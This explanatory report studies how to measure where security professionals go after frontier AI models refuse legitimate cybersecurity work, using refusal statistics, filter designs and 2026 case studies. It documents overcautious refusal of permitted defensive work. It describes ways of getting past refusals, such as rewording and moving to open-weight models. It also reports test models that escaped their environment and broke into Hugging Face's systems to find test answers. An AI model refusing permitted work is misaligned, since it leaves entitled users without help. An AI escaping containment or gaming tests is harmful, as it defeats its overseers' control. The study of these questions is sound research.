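# Measuring where users go after a frontier AI model refuses legitimate security work

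## What displacement after a refusal means

Frontier AI models, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, are the most capable general-purpose models that companies sell access to. The newest are very good at breaking into computer systems. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them, even in many well-defended systems and without a human directing each step. Providers therefore use training, filters, account checks and monitoring as safeguards against misuse.

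Those safeguards also stop people who are entitled to the help. Security testing, analysis or defence is legitimate when the owner of the system or material has given permission, and much of it uses the same techniques as criminals. A professional who meets a refusal may turn to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. These models usually have weaker safeguards. Soni and Singh's Reuters report, *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, described fears that restrictions on American models could drive customers to Chinese rivals in this way. Others reword the request, apply to the provider for looser safeguards, do the work by hand or drop it.

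Displacement occurs when a user goes elsewhere and would not have done so without the refusal. It is difficult to measure mainly because that requires knowing what users would have done if the model had helped them. A provider can count its refusals, and a survey can count the security professionals who use open-weight models, but neither count provides that information.

### Why a defender's request looks like an attacker's

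In a penetration test, a specialist attacks an organisation's systems at its request, to find the ways in before a criminal does. Red-teaming is a broader exercise in which a team imitates a real adversary to see whether the defenders notice and stop it. (The word can also mean testing an AI model's safeguards.) Malware analysis means taking hostile software apart to learn what it does and how to detect it. After a break-in, incident response means finding out what the intruder did, getting them out and repairing the damage.

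A tester who has gained a foothold on a client's web server may ask a model how to get administrator rights from there. An intruder on the same server would ask for the same thing, perhaps in the same words. The tester has a signed contract, but the model never sees it, and an intruder can claim to have one too. Soni and Singh report that attackers in recent AI-enabled breaches did trick models into treating their work as defence. Incident responders have a related problem, because to ask what an attacker's commands did, they have to paste in the commands. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), from the AI hosting company Hugging Face, reports that the guardrails of commercial models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

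Anthropic has published the fullest account of which cybersecurity requests a provider refuses. For Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, Anthropic sorts these requests into four categories. A capability is "dual use" if it serves both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | What the filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing malware or ransomware, evading antivirus software | Block |
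| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, red-teaming, exploit development, bug bounties | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Incident response, malware reverse engineering, log analysis, patching | Allow; any block is probably an error |

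Anthropic's filter can refuse both a penetration tester and an incident responder, the tester by design and the responder by mistake. Anthropic says openly that high-risk dual-use activities are part of security professionals' daily work, and that only context separates legitimate from harmful use: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" Anyone who counts only the filter's mistakes will therefore leave out nearly all penetration testers and red teams, although their work is just as legitimate. Even the prohibited category contains some authorised work, since Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use techniques such as defence evasion.

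The mistakes are also partly deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin," which means the company sets its filters to trigger on some requests it knows are likely benign so that fewer harmful ones slip past. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The model returned from a suspension on 1 July 2026 with a new filter that flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A person can therefore lose help with security work without asking for anything that resembles an attack.

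OpenAI draws its line differently, based more on the scale and autonomy of the task than on the type of job. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its policy for those models allows security education, debugging and human-led searches for vulnerabilities in code. It restricts long autonomous vulnerability research and chained exploitation of other people's live systems. The same penetration tester might work all morning without a refusal on one provider's model and be refused within the first minute on another's.

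A refusal alone is not evidence against the user. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that running into a real-time block does not by itself indicate a violation.

### How a refusal reaches the user

For measurement purposes, a refusal is any point at which safeguards keep a user from getting the requested help, even if the model never explicitly declines.

In the simplest case, the company has trained the model itself to decline certain requests, and the user gets either a short explanation or an answer with the sensitive step missing. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make its refusals more conservative for users flagged as potentially high risk, according to the model's safety overview. Two testers can therefore send identical requests and get different results because of their accounts' histories.

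Providers also run classifiers, separate AI systems that read the conversation and can stop the main model from responding. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI uses a fast classifier to decide whether a message touches on a sensitive domain. If it does, a slower reasoning model classifies the response by type of threat and blocks it if the risk is high. The filters on Fable 5 check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. An incident responder who attaches a server log and asks an innocent question about it can therefore trigger a block because of text the attacker wrote in the log.

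Some refusals happen mid-task. For the two larger GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If that activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text shown to the user while another check runs, then either resumes or cuts the answer off. The user may be left with a partial answer, which can be anywhere from very useful to useless.

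When a classifier flags a request about offensive security techniques in Fable 5 or its update, Fable 5.1, the system usually reruns it on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, in the same conversation. It shows a notice and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus 4.8 unless the user switches back. Switching back may not help, since the original request is still in the conversation and can trigger the same filter again; Anthropic suggests editing the message first. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation instead. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may also refuse. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists exploit generation, penetration testing and scanning compiled programs for flaws among the requests that may move from Opus 5 or 5.5 to Opus 4.8, while requests to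 scan source code stay on the original model.

Studies of displacement should count transfers to an older model, but record them separately from flat refusals. A tester who asked for the strongest model's help and got an older model's has not received what they asked for, and may look for it elsewhere. A study that leaves transfers out would miss those departures. There is still a case for not calling a transfer a refusal. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic contrasted the two and described a reply from Opus as a far better experience than an outright refusal, which is probably right for the user.

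Unlike people in a chat window, software developers who reach models through an API, an interface for programs, are not transferred to another model by default. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that each call must include an instruction to fall back to Opus 4.8, or it returns a refusal. If several AI agents share a job, only the agent that received the refusal moves to the older model, and the rest continue with Fable. One security task can therefore be partly refused and partly served, which matters if the session is the unit of counting.

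Repeated refusals can also affect a user's account. If a user repeatedly attempts exploit chaining, OpenAI may block the account's requests more strictly, prompt the user to apply for trusted access, or, in more worrying cases, suspend the account. A defender who rewords a blocked request several times may therefore change how the system treats their next request.

A model could in principle refuse without telling the user, and the session would then be miscounted as one the model had served with a poor answer. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's launch text, in which the company planned to make Fable 5 less effective on requests to help build frontier language models without telling the user. This never applied to cybersecurity, and Anthropic now lists requests to help build frontier language models among those that fall back visibly.

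### Where refused users go

A destination is whatever the user does next. The destinations differ a good deal in who can observe them.

- The user rewords the request and finishes on the same model. Rewording may mean adding context about the engagement, removing alarming vocabulary or splitting the task into smaller pieces. The provider can see all of it.
- The user continues on an older or weaker model from the same provider, either because the system moved them or because they chose to. OpenAI offers a button of this kind in ChatGPT and in its coding tool Codex. The provider can see this too, provided that it logs the right thing.
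- The user takes the task to another company's closed model. That company sees the request arrive but has no way of knowing that a refusal preceded it.
- The user takes it to an open-weight model. If a hosting firm runs the model, the firm has a record. If the user runs it locally, no provider has one. Hugging Face did its forensic analysis on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on its own infrastructure, and none of the attacker's data left the building, so to speak.
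- The user applies for verified access, a programme that relaxes safeguards for people who have proved who they are and what they do.
- The user does the work by hand or with conventional tools, or abandons it.

After a refusal, a user may switch to a local model or a rival's model, spend a week doing the work manually, or cancel the project. In each case, the refusing provider sees only that the user stops sending requests, so even good records can't show it which of these happened.

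### One example and three answers

As an invented example, suppose a model refuses 1,000 sessions of legitimate security work and someone follows each one to its end. In 400 sessions, the user rewords the request and finishes on the same model. Users finish another 200 on the provider's older model, 150 on an open-weight model and 100 on another company's closed model. In 50, the user gets verified access, and in the remaining 100, the user works by hand or gives up.

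Suppose also that the model helped straight away in 1,000 comparable sessions, and that users finished 920 of them on the same model, 50 on an open-weight model and 30 elsewhere.

| Where the session finished | Refused | Served | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 400 | 920 | −520 |
| Open-weight model | 150 | 50 | +100 |
| Anywhere else, including work by hand and abandonment | 450 | 30 | +420 |

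How much use did the refusals send to open-weight models? Three answers are available, and all are correct.

The raw share is 150 out of 1,000, or 15%. It measures where refused work ends up, whatever the reason. This is useful to a security manager who worries about the quality of analysis done on weaker models, because a poor analysis is just as poor if the analyst would have used that model anyway.

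The excess over the served group is 15% minus 5%, or 10 percentage points. This is displacement to open-weight models as defined above. A provider considering relaxing its policy needs this figure because, if it had served those 1,000 sessions, about 100 fewer would have finished on open-weight models. The other 50 would have gone there anyway.

The diversion ratio is the fraction of the refusing model's lost use that goes to one particular destination. The refusals cost the model 520 sessions (920 minus 400), and open-weight models gained 100 of them on balance, so the ratio is 10/52, or about 19%. In symbols, if $r$ is a share of the refused sessions and $s$ the matching share of the served ones,

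$$D_{\text{open}} = \frac{r_{\text{open}} - s_{\text{open}}}{s_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{same}}} = \frac{0.15 - 0.05}{0.92 - 0.40} \approx 0.19$$

The diversion ratio comes from the economics of competition. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) describes it as a measure of how demand shifts when a product's price or availability changes, and credits Conlon and Mortimer (2021). A refusal is a change in availability that affects one customer for one request. The ratio is the right figure for comparing substitutes. If every session has exactly one ending, the ratios for all destinations add up to 100%, so a ratio of 19% for open weights means that 81% of the lost use went somewhere else.

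The ratio is a poor guide to the scale of displacement, though. If rewording had worked in 800 of the refused sessions instead of 400, the model would have lost only 120, and if open-weight models had picked up 23 of those, the ratio would still be about 19%, even though displacement would have fallen from 10 points to a little over 2. The claim "19% of refused users go to open-weight models" is also false in the original example, because the 19% is a share of lost use, and most of a typical provider's refused users may not be lost at all.

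The diversion ratio also depends on whether the denominator counts sessions lost by the refusing model or by its provider. The calculation treats the provider's older model as a separate destination, which is right if the question concerns the refusing model. If the question concerns the provider's total use, the 200 sessions on the older model and the 50 with verified access count as retained. The provider then loses between 270 and 300 sessions, depending on how many of the 30 served sessions that finished "elsewhere" were on its own other models. For the same user behavior, the diversion ratio to open weights rises to between 33% and 37%.

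A logging mistake can have a similar effect. Bricken and colleagues warn developers that usage statistics will be wrong if they are recorded under the requested model when a fallback model answered. If all 200 sessions on the older model were automatic transfers, and the log credited them to the model the user requested, the apparent loss would shrink from 520 to 320 and the ratio would be 31%. They recommend reading the usage record attached to each response, which names the model that produced it.

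Even with perfect logs, the provider could fill in only part of the table alone. It would see the 400, the 200 and the 50, but the other 350 sessions would just stop. From its own records, it could conclude only that between 0% and 35% of refused sessions went to open-weight models, which is too wide a range to settle any argument about policy.

Measuring displacement requires comparing refused users with comparable users whose requests were served. Users whose requests trigger a filter tend to ask for riskier things than other users, and they may have been more inclined towards open-weight models from the start. If so, comparing them with users who asked ordinary security questions would overstate how many moved to open-weight models because of the refusal.

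### Users who already had another model

The 50 served sessions that finish on an open-weight model are there because of multihoming, the regular use of several models by the same person or organisation. If these users already did much of their work on open-weight models, 830 served sessions might finish on the same model, 140 on open weights and 30 elsewhere. With the refused group unchanged, the raw share among refused sessions would still be 15%, but the excess would fall to one point and the diversion ratio to 1/43, or about 2%. Just as many users would answer yes if surveyed on whether they used an open-weight model after the refusal.

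Multihoming seems to be common. Fradkin studied OpenRouter, a marketplace through which apps send requests to hundreds of models, from January to April 2025. The four popular apps he looked at closely, two for coding and two for chat, all used a mix of models. In the coding apps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet led and Gemini 2.5 Pro came second, with substantial use of DeepSeek, an open-weight model. But this is evidence about apps, and each user of an app might use only one model even if the app as a whole uses several. The data are also well over a year old and do not single out security work. They are enough to show that we shouldn't assume a baseline of zero open-weight use, but not to estimate the baseline for penetration testers.

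Having a second model available also makes real displacement easier. Someone already running an open-weight model needs no new account or hardware and can move a refused request to it in seconds. Multihoming therefore inflates the raw share and may also raise the true figure. Only a comparison with served sessions can separate the two effects.

Recording only where each session finished, as the example does, can also hide movement. Suppose a tester normally does the exploit work on a closed model and writes the report on an open-weight one. After a refusal, the tester does both on the open-weight model. Half the job has moved, but the study would show no change because the session still ends with the report on the open-weight model. Where people split their work like this, the study has to count sub-tasks or the amount of text each model processed.

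### The next request, the next week and the next contract

The example followed each session to its end and stopped there. A different stopping point would give different figures, even for the same people.

Much of what happens at the next request after a refusal depends on the product's design. A Claude user with automatic switching on will move to Opus 4.8 without choosing to, while a developer whose program has no fallback instruction gets only a refusal and has to decide what to do next. Measuring at the next request will capture rewording, which is quick, but very little use of verified access, which requires an application.

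Some of those first moves change within a week or so. A tester who successfully reworded a request on Monday may have tired of doing so and installed a local model by Thursday. The session count includes that person among the 400 who stayed, but a count of users after a week would show that they had left. Others will have returned from a stopgap model to the original one with verified access. There is little direct evidence on how long users take to settle. Fradkin found that use of newly released models jumps and then stabilises within a few weeks, which suggests that a window of a day or two would be too short. But model releases are public news, while refusals happen to individual users, so the timing may not carry over. Fradkin also points out that short-run and long-run responses to a price change may differ, and there is no obvious reason to expect otherwise for refusals.

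The longest window runs to the next contract or incident, for which an organisation decides in advance which model to use. Based on its own case, Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. A team that follows this advice will send the next attacker's logs straight to its local model, so the hosted model will receive no request to refuse. A study that begins with a list of refusals will miss this displacement, and will even show an improvement because refusals of incident responders will have become rarer. To detect it, the study has to follow organisations and all of their security work, including work that never reached the refusing model.

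A long measurement window, however, may also include moves that refusals did not cause. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it for everyone on 12 June, after the US government applied export controls. It restored access on 1 July with the stricter filter. A security team that moved to an open-weight model during those weeks might have been reacting to a refusal, to the suspension or to the risk of another suspension. A simple comparison of May with July would count all of these moves as responses to refusals.

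## Counting refusals of legitimate work

Every measure of displacement starts from a count of refusals. To turn that count into a rate, a researcher needs a set of legitimate requests.

1. Collect requests whose authorisation someone can document, for example from a penetration test with a signed contract, a company's own incident responders or an official competition.
2. Send each request to the models of interest several times, since answers vary from run to run, or take the original exchanges from logs. Keep the full response, any error code, the stated reason for stopping and the name of the model that answered.
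3. Classify the outcomes under rules fixed in advance, and have people check a sample.
4. Report rates by task and by model, with the number of requests behind each rate, the model version, the date and whether the provider's filters were running.

The first step is hardest for providers, because they have the requests but no record of the contracts. Outside researchers can get documented requests, but only from organisations willing to share them. The measured refusal rate also depends on the mix of requests. If a set gives a yearly request the same weight as a daily one, its refusal rate won't match what any working team experiences. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging requests on five properties, including how often legitimate users make them.

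### Refusals in a cyber defence competition

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) solved the authorisation problem by studying the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where teams of American students defend live systems against professional attackers, with the organisers' permission. The researchers, from the data company Scale AI, analysed 2,390 exchanges between competitors and AI models, each with one prompt and one response.

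| Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|
| All 2,390 | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | 6.6% |
| With attack vocabulary / without | 30.5% / 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation / without | 21.8% / 11.6% |
| Attack vocabulary and authorisation / attack vocabulary alone | 50.0% / 28.7% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
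| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

All three models date from 2024 and predate the filters on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The overall rate is close to the unweighted average of the three models' rates, which suggests that each model supplied about 800 responses. If different teams used different models, part of the gap between Claude and Llama may come from differences between the teams.

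"Attack vocabulary" means any of eleven words, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell". Campbell and colleagues describe the prompts with and without these words as semantically equivalent, but they sorted existing prompts rather than writing matched pairs, so students who used the word "payload" may also have been asking for riskier things. The percentages also imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 prompts contained any of the words, and that roughly 255 of the 291 refusals, nearly nine in ten, came from prompts without them.

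The researchers also trained classifiers to predict which prompts a model had refused, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only the attack words and statements of authorisation scored 0.57, while one given a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.83. Telling analysts to avoid certain words is therefore unlikely to eliminate most refusals.

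The most quoted result is that stating one's authorisation makes refusal more likely, with the refusal rate reaching 50% when the prompt also contains attack vocabulary. Judging from the published percentages, there were only about ten prompts of this kind, and the models refused five. With so few prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 76%, which includes the 28.7% refusal rate for attack vocabulary alone.

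The broader comparison, 21.8% against 11.6%, rests on perhaps 130 prompts that state authorisation. It is more solid as a correlation, but people may mention their authorisation because they know the request looks bad, or because a model has just refused an earlier version. Campbell and colleagues tried to isolate the effect by rewriting refused prompts without the statement, which lowered the refusal rate from 21.8% to 13.7%, a change of about ten answers. They report no control in which they sent the refused prompts again unchanged, and some of those would probably have been answered on a second attempt anyway.

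One of the rewritten prompts asked Llama for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, for a competition try-out. The request was authorised, but such password attacks fall into the high-risk category that Anthropic blocks on Fable 5 by design. Reporting these intended refusals separately from mistaken ones lets a provider see how many refusals better filters could prevent and how many would require a policy change.

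### Deciding what counts as a refusal

Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching the responses for set phrases. Some, such as "I can't help", are unambiguous, but others, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", might well appear in a helpful answer. Under these rules, a response that correctly tells a student that a process on the server is potentially malicious would count as a refusal. Such sentences are common in malware analysis and incident response, so the method may inflate refusal rates for these tasks, where the rates look most alarming.

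Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand. The phrase search had flagged 50% of them as refusals, while the researchers judged 35% to be refusals. The two sets of labels matched on 80% of the responses. These figures imply that 65 of the 100 flagged responses were real refusals and that the search missed five refusals among the 100 unflagged responses.

The published rates are not necessarily upper bounds, although the researchers conclude that they are. The search flagged only 12.2% of the full data set, so flagged responses are heavily overrepresented in a sample where they make up half. If the 200 were a fair sample within each half, about 189 of the 291 flagged responses were real refusals, and the search missed about 105 more among the 2,099 responses it did not flag. The corrected total is 294, or 12.3%, almost the same as before. The overall rate may therefore be about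 right, even though about a third of the flagged responses were not refusals and about a third of the real refusals went unflagged. The rates for individual tasks could still be wrong, because the two kinds of error need not cancel within a task.

Software can also mistake a technical fault for a refusal. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target*, had four models attack a deliberately vulnerable server 100 times each. An early draft reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude Sonnet 4. Erdem then checked the logs and found that all 91 recorded refusals were the same error message, which Anthropic's servers send when they are overloaded. The experiment's program had recorded nearly every failed call to Anthropic as a refusal.

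Several clues suggested a fault. The error messages came back in about half a second, while real answers took two to five seconds. In one run, Claude had already carried out four steps of the attack under the same instructions when the error arrived. Other developers reported the same overload that night. Erdem withdrew the 42% figure, and the corrected number of refusals is zero.

The mistaken figure looked plausible partly because overload errors cluster. After one recorded refusal, the next reply in the same run was also recorded as a refusal 88% of the time, which resembled a model consistently refusing a task. Counting runs instead of calls also made the figure look worse, since the errors affected 42 of Claude's 100 runs but only 8% of its 1,135 calls.

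Benchmark scores can also omit refusals. *PentestEval* (2025), which tests models on separate stages of a penetration test, reruns any request that a model refuses and leaves the refusal out of the model's score. This makes sense for measuring skill, but readers who see only the final scores can't tell that any model refused.

Rules like the following would prevent most of these errors.

| What the log shows | How to code it |
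|---|---|
| The model declines, or leaves out the sensitive step | Refusal by the model |
| The provider's interface reports a safety stop | Refusal by a filter |
| An older model answers | Transfer |
| The answer breaks off after a safety check | Partial refusal |
| Full answer with a warning attached | Served |
| A real attempt that fails or is wrong | Served; record the failure separately |
| Overload, rate limit or timeout | Service error; rerun and leave out of the rate |
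| Vague advice where the user asked for something specific | Send to a human rater |

The last row is the hardest to judge because vague advice can come from a cautious model or an incapable one. A rater who knows the field can often tell which by checking whether the same model gives specifics on an equally hard but harmless question. Researchers should publish how many flagged and unflagged responses were in each sample they checked by hand, so that others can correct the headline rate as above.

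### Why the penetration-testing study found no refusals

The two studies appear to conflict. Models refused students 12.2% of the time, mostly over defensive questions. In Erdem's study the task was to break into a server, yet none of the four models kept refusing after the authorisation was restated once. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o-mini and the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder 14B. Each worked as an agent, issuing commands and reading the results for up to 25 turns. With no such refusals in 100 runs, the true rate for each model could still be as high as 3.7% at 95% confidence. The upper limit for Claude should be somewhat higher, because the overload cut 39 of its runs short.

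The difference in tasks makes the result harder to explain, since models ought to refuse attacks more often than defence. Retries don't explain it either. Campbell and colleagues counted the first response, whereas Erdem's program answered a refusal in the first two turns by stressing that the test was authorised. But once the server errors are removed, the logs contain no refusals. The program could have missed refusals written in plain prose without the expected label, because it treated them as formatting mistakes and asked again. Erdem searched Claude's logs for phrases such as "I can't" and found no refusals of that kind.

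Newer or smaller models might refuse less, and the two studies have no models in common. *PentestEval* includes GPT-4o, which refused 10.2% of the competition prompts. In the benchmark's 648 first attempts at writing or revising exploits, before any rerun, all the tested models together refused six times (0.93%), and GPT-4o accounted for one of the six. So neither retries nor the choice of model can explain the whole gap.

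Two explanations remain, the counting rules and the setting. *PentestEval* counts a refusal only when the model clearly makes no attempt at the task, while the phrase search in the competition study also counts some helpful answers as refusals. An agent works inside a program whose instructions describe a professional assessment and specify one small step at a time, whereas a student types a single question, often without context, and the model has to infer its purpose. Both probably contribute, but the published data don't show how much. An experiment could separate them by running the competition prompts through Erdem's program and the program's attack steps through a plain chat, then coding all the answers under the same rules.

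That experiment should also vary whether the prompt says the work is authorised. Every one of Erdem's runs included that statement, so the study cannot show whether it helped. Another study suggests that testers should leave the contract out of the prompt, but in Erdem's study every prompt mentioned authorisation and every model cooperated. A randomised comparison on the same tasks would show testers whether to mention it.

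### Rates that providers publish

Most refusals in these studies came from the models themselves. In the newest products, separate filters do much of the refusing, so tests that leave them out can be badly misleading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, shows how much results with and without filters can differ.

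Anthropic tested the model without the extra filters on a set of harmless requests about sensitive subjects. The model refused none of them through the API and 0.34% in the company's own chat product. The requests covered sixteen policy areas, most of them unrelated to security. In a more relevant test, Anthropic gave its coding agent 61 permitted security requests, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities or analysing the output of a penetration test, ten times each. The model helped 98.4% of the time, compared with 96.9% to 99.7% for three other recent Claude models.

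With the filters on, they fired consistently on every cyber capability test Anthropic tried. Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on such tasks because Opus 4.8 does them instead. Those tests include building working exploits, so they are riskier than most of the 61 requests and the two results aren't directly comparable. But the 98.4% figure would still mislead a security team that chose a model based on it.

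Anthropic comes closest to measuring a false-positive rate for defenders in a third test. It sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and used an AI grader to pick out the purely defensive sessions. It then compared how much of that work each model's filters would block. The card shows the rates in a chart and states in the text that Fable 5.1 blocks significantly less than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The card gives no rate for penetration testers and red teams, because Anthropic blocks most of their work by design.

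A falling block rate can also reflect a change in the rules. Anthropic stopped blocking searches for vulnerabilities in source code when it applied Fable 5's cyber filter to Opus 5, and it later did the same for Fable 5.1. Comparing Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 therefore mixes two improvements, a more accurate filter and a more permissive policy. A researcher could separate them by scoring both models on tasks that both policies allowed.

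When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it announced that the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on total disruption, not a false-positive rate. Because it is an average across all users, the rate for security work could be much higher. If 2% of all sessions involved security work, the safeguards could block every one of them and the overall figure could still be under 5%.

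The other figure came with Fable 5.1. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. That could mean a fall from 50 interventions per 100 sessions to 20, or from 5 to 2. Without the starting rate, a security manager cannot tell which is closer to their own team's experience.

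### Why a benchmark rate is not a field rate

Even a perfect benchmark run with all filters on would not give the refusal rate that a company finds in its own logs, mainly because users learn which requests get blocked. An analyst whose malware questions are repeatedly blocked soon stops asking them.

Suppose a team has 100 tasks a week that it would like to give a model. The filter never blocks 60 of them and blocks each of the other 40 half the time, so the team initially gets 20 refusals, a rate of 20%. After a month, the analysts have given up on sending 30 of those 40 tasks. They now make 70 requests and get five refusals, a rate of about 7%. The refusal rate has fallen even though the safeguards are just as strict and the team is getting less help.

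Real logs may well show this effect. Anthropic recommends Opus 5 with verified access to people whose security work cannot run on Fable, and everyone who takes that advice removes difficult requests from Fable's traffic. Axios quotes Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between models, as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. If the most frequently blocked customers leave first, the refusal rate among those who remain will fall. The traffic that Anthropic sampled from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 has the same weakness, since it contains only what people thought worth asking those models.

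Retries, by contrast, raise the field rate. If an analyst rewords a refused task four times before giving up, the log shows five refusals where a benchmark would count one. The material that users work on can also raise the rate. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against hidden hostile instructions of the kind an attacker might plant in a file or web page. Roughly half of the coding runs fell back to Opus 4.8, compared with fewer than 10% of the runs that involved operating a computer or using other tools. The planted text may have triggered many of these transfers. If so, incident responders, who regularly read what attackers wrote, will have a higher refusal rate than a benchmark of tidy questions suggests.

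A researcher can correct for some of this by keeping a fixed set of authorised requests and replaying it every month. If the refusal rate falls in the logs but stays level in the replay, the fall comes from a change in the users rather than the safeguards. The replay should run through the same product and type of account that the team uses, because an account's history can affect what the provider refuses.

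### From requests to tasks

When an agent is doing the work, one refusal can also stop a job that involves dozens of requests. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent responding to an intrusion might fail but report the task complete while the system remains exposed.

Suppose an agent needs 30 requests to investigate a break-in, and the model refuses each with probability 2%. If the refusals are independent, the chance that the agent meets at least one is

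$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n = 1 - 0.98^{30} \approx 0.45$$

A refusal rate that sounds negligible per request thus affects nearly half of all investigations. Whether it stops them depends on what the agent does next. Erdem's program shows that a developer can build in an automatic second attempt. If the agent recovers from 80% of refusals, by rewording or by finding another way, only 0.4% of requests end the task, and the chance of a stopped investigation falls to about 11%:

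$$1 - (1 - 0.02 \times 0.2)^{30} \approx 0.11$$

The independence assumption is usually wrong, because refusals cluster by subject. If 4% of investigations involve malware that makes the model refuse half of all requests, and the other 96% have no refusals, the average is still 2% per request. But only 4% of investigations are affected, instead of the 45% expected under independence. For jobs of 30 requests each, a per-request rate of 2% could mean that anywhere from 2% to 60% of jobs include a refusal.

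Refusals cluster somewhat in the competition data. Campbell and colleagues compared each prompt with the ten closest to it in meaning. Models had refused 32.7% of these neighbours when the original prompt was refused, and 12.3% when it was answered. Erdem's server errors were not refusals, but they show how much clustering can matter. They hit 8% of calls, and Claude's runs averaged about 11 calls each. If the errors were independent, roughly 61% of runs would have had at least one, but 42% did. Part of the gap arises because an error often ended the run, which left less time for another.

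Some products create the clustering themselves. One flagged request in Claude can move the rest of the conversation to Opus 4.8. In a conversation of 30 requests, a log that counts only the flagged request would show one transfer, even if the older model answered the last 25. For agents, recording whole tasks is therefore better. The record would show whether each task included a refusal, at which step, how many later requests went to another model, and whether the agent finished the job.

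## Recording what refused practitioners did next

A refusal log ends at the refusal, so it doesn't show where the user went next. Accounts of what testers and incident responders did after a refusal come mainly from blog posts, interviews and trade news, and each writer kept the details that suited the story. Researchers can compare these accounts by recording the same seven fields for each.

| Field | What to enter |
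|---|---|
| Task | The job, the material involved and who gave permission |
| Refusing model | Product, version and date, and whether the user reached it through a chat window, a coding tool or the API |
| Form of refusal | Flat no, partial answer, stop in mid-task or transfer |
| Next step | The first thing the user did, including a retry or a new wording |
| Destination | Where the task finished, and on whose machines |
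| Other motives | Any reason for the move besides the refusal, and whether the user already held it |
| Result | Whether the user finished the work, how long it took and who checked it |

Each record covers one refused task. A company that was refused on two tasks gets two records, and ten articles about the same task share one. If no account gives the information for a field, the researcher should enter "unknown", because a plausible guess will be counted as a fact when the records are totaled.

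Four cases from 2026 are detailed enough to code, at least in part. They involve Hugging Face; the team of AI researcher and teacher Andrew Ng; ExtraHop, which sells threat detection; and OpenCode, which makes an open-source coding agent.

| Case | Task | Refusing model | Form of refusal | Next step and destination | Other motives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Analyse the log of a live intrusion | Claude Opus and Fable, perhaps others | Blocks on most of the work | GLM-5.2 on its own machines | Keeping attacker data and credentials in-house | Analysis done in hours |
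| Ng's team | Security review of its own code | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Offer of a weaker model; stop in mid-task | Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 in the team's own agent | Promotes open models and that agent | Review done, by the team's account |
| ExtraHop | Lab investigation of an attack on a Windows flaw | Many, unnamed | Refusal, details unknown | New wording, mostly on the same models | Wants freedom to change models | Most models finished; one never did |
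| OpenCode | Response to an attack | A hosted model | Refusal, details unknown | Verified access | Unknown | Access granted; effect unknown |

### Hugging Face's switch during an intrusion

The intruder at Hugging Face was an AI agent. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training organisation SANS, explains that OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models with their refusals turned down. The models found a previously unknown flaw, escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems to look for the test answers. They left more than 17,000 recorded events (17,600, according to TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026)). Hugging Face wanted AI agents to read the whole log, rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

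In its first post, on 16 July, Hugging Face blamed "frontier models behind commercial APIs" without naming any. TechTarget identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. OpenAI's models may have refused too, since the post refers to "providers" in the plural, but according to Telkom University's *AI safety regulations in the U.S. could give hackers an edge* (2026), Hugging Face has named only Anthropic. A coder should therefore enter the two Claude models and list OpenAI only as a possibility.

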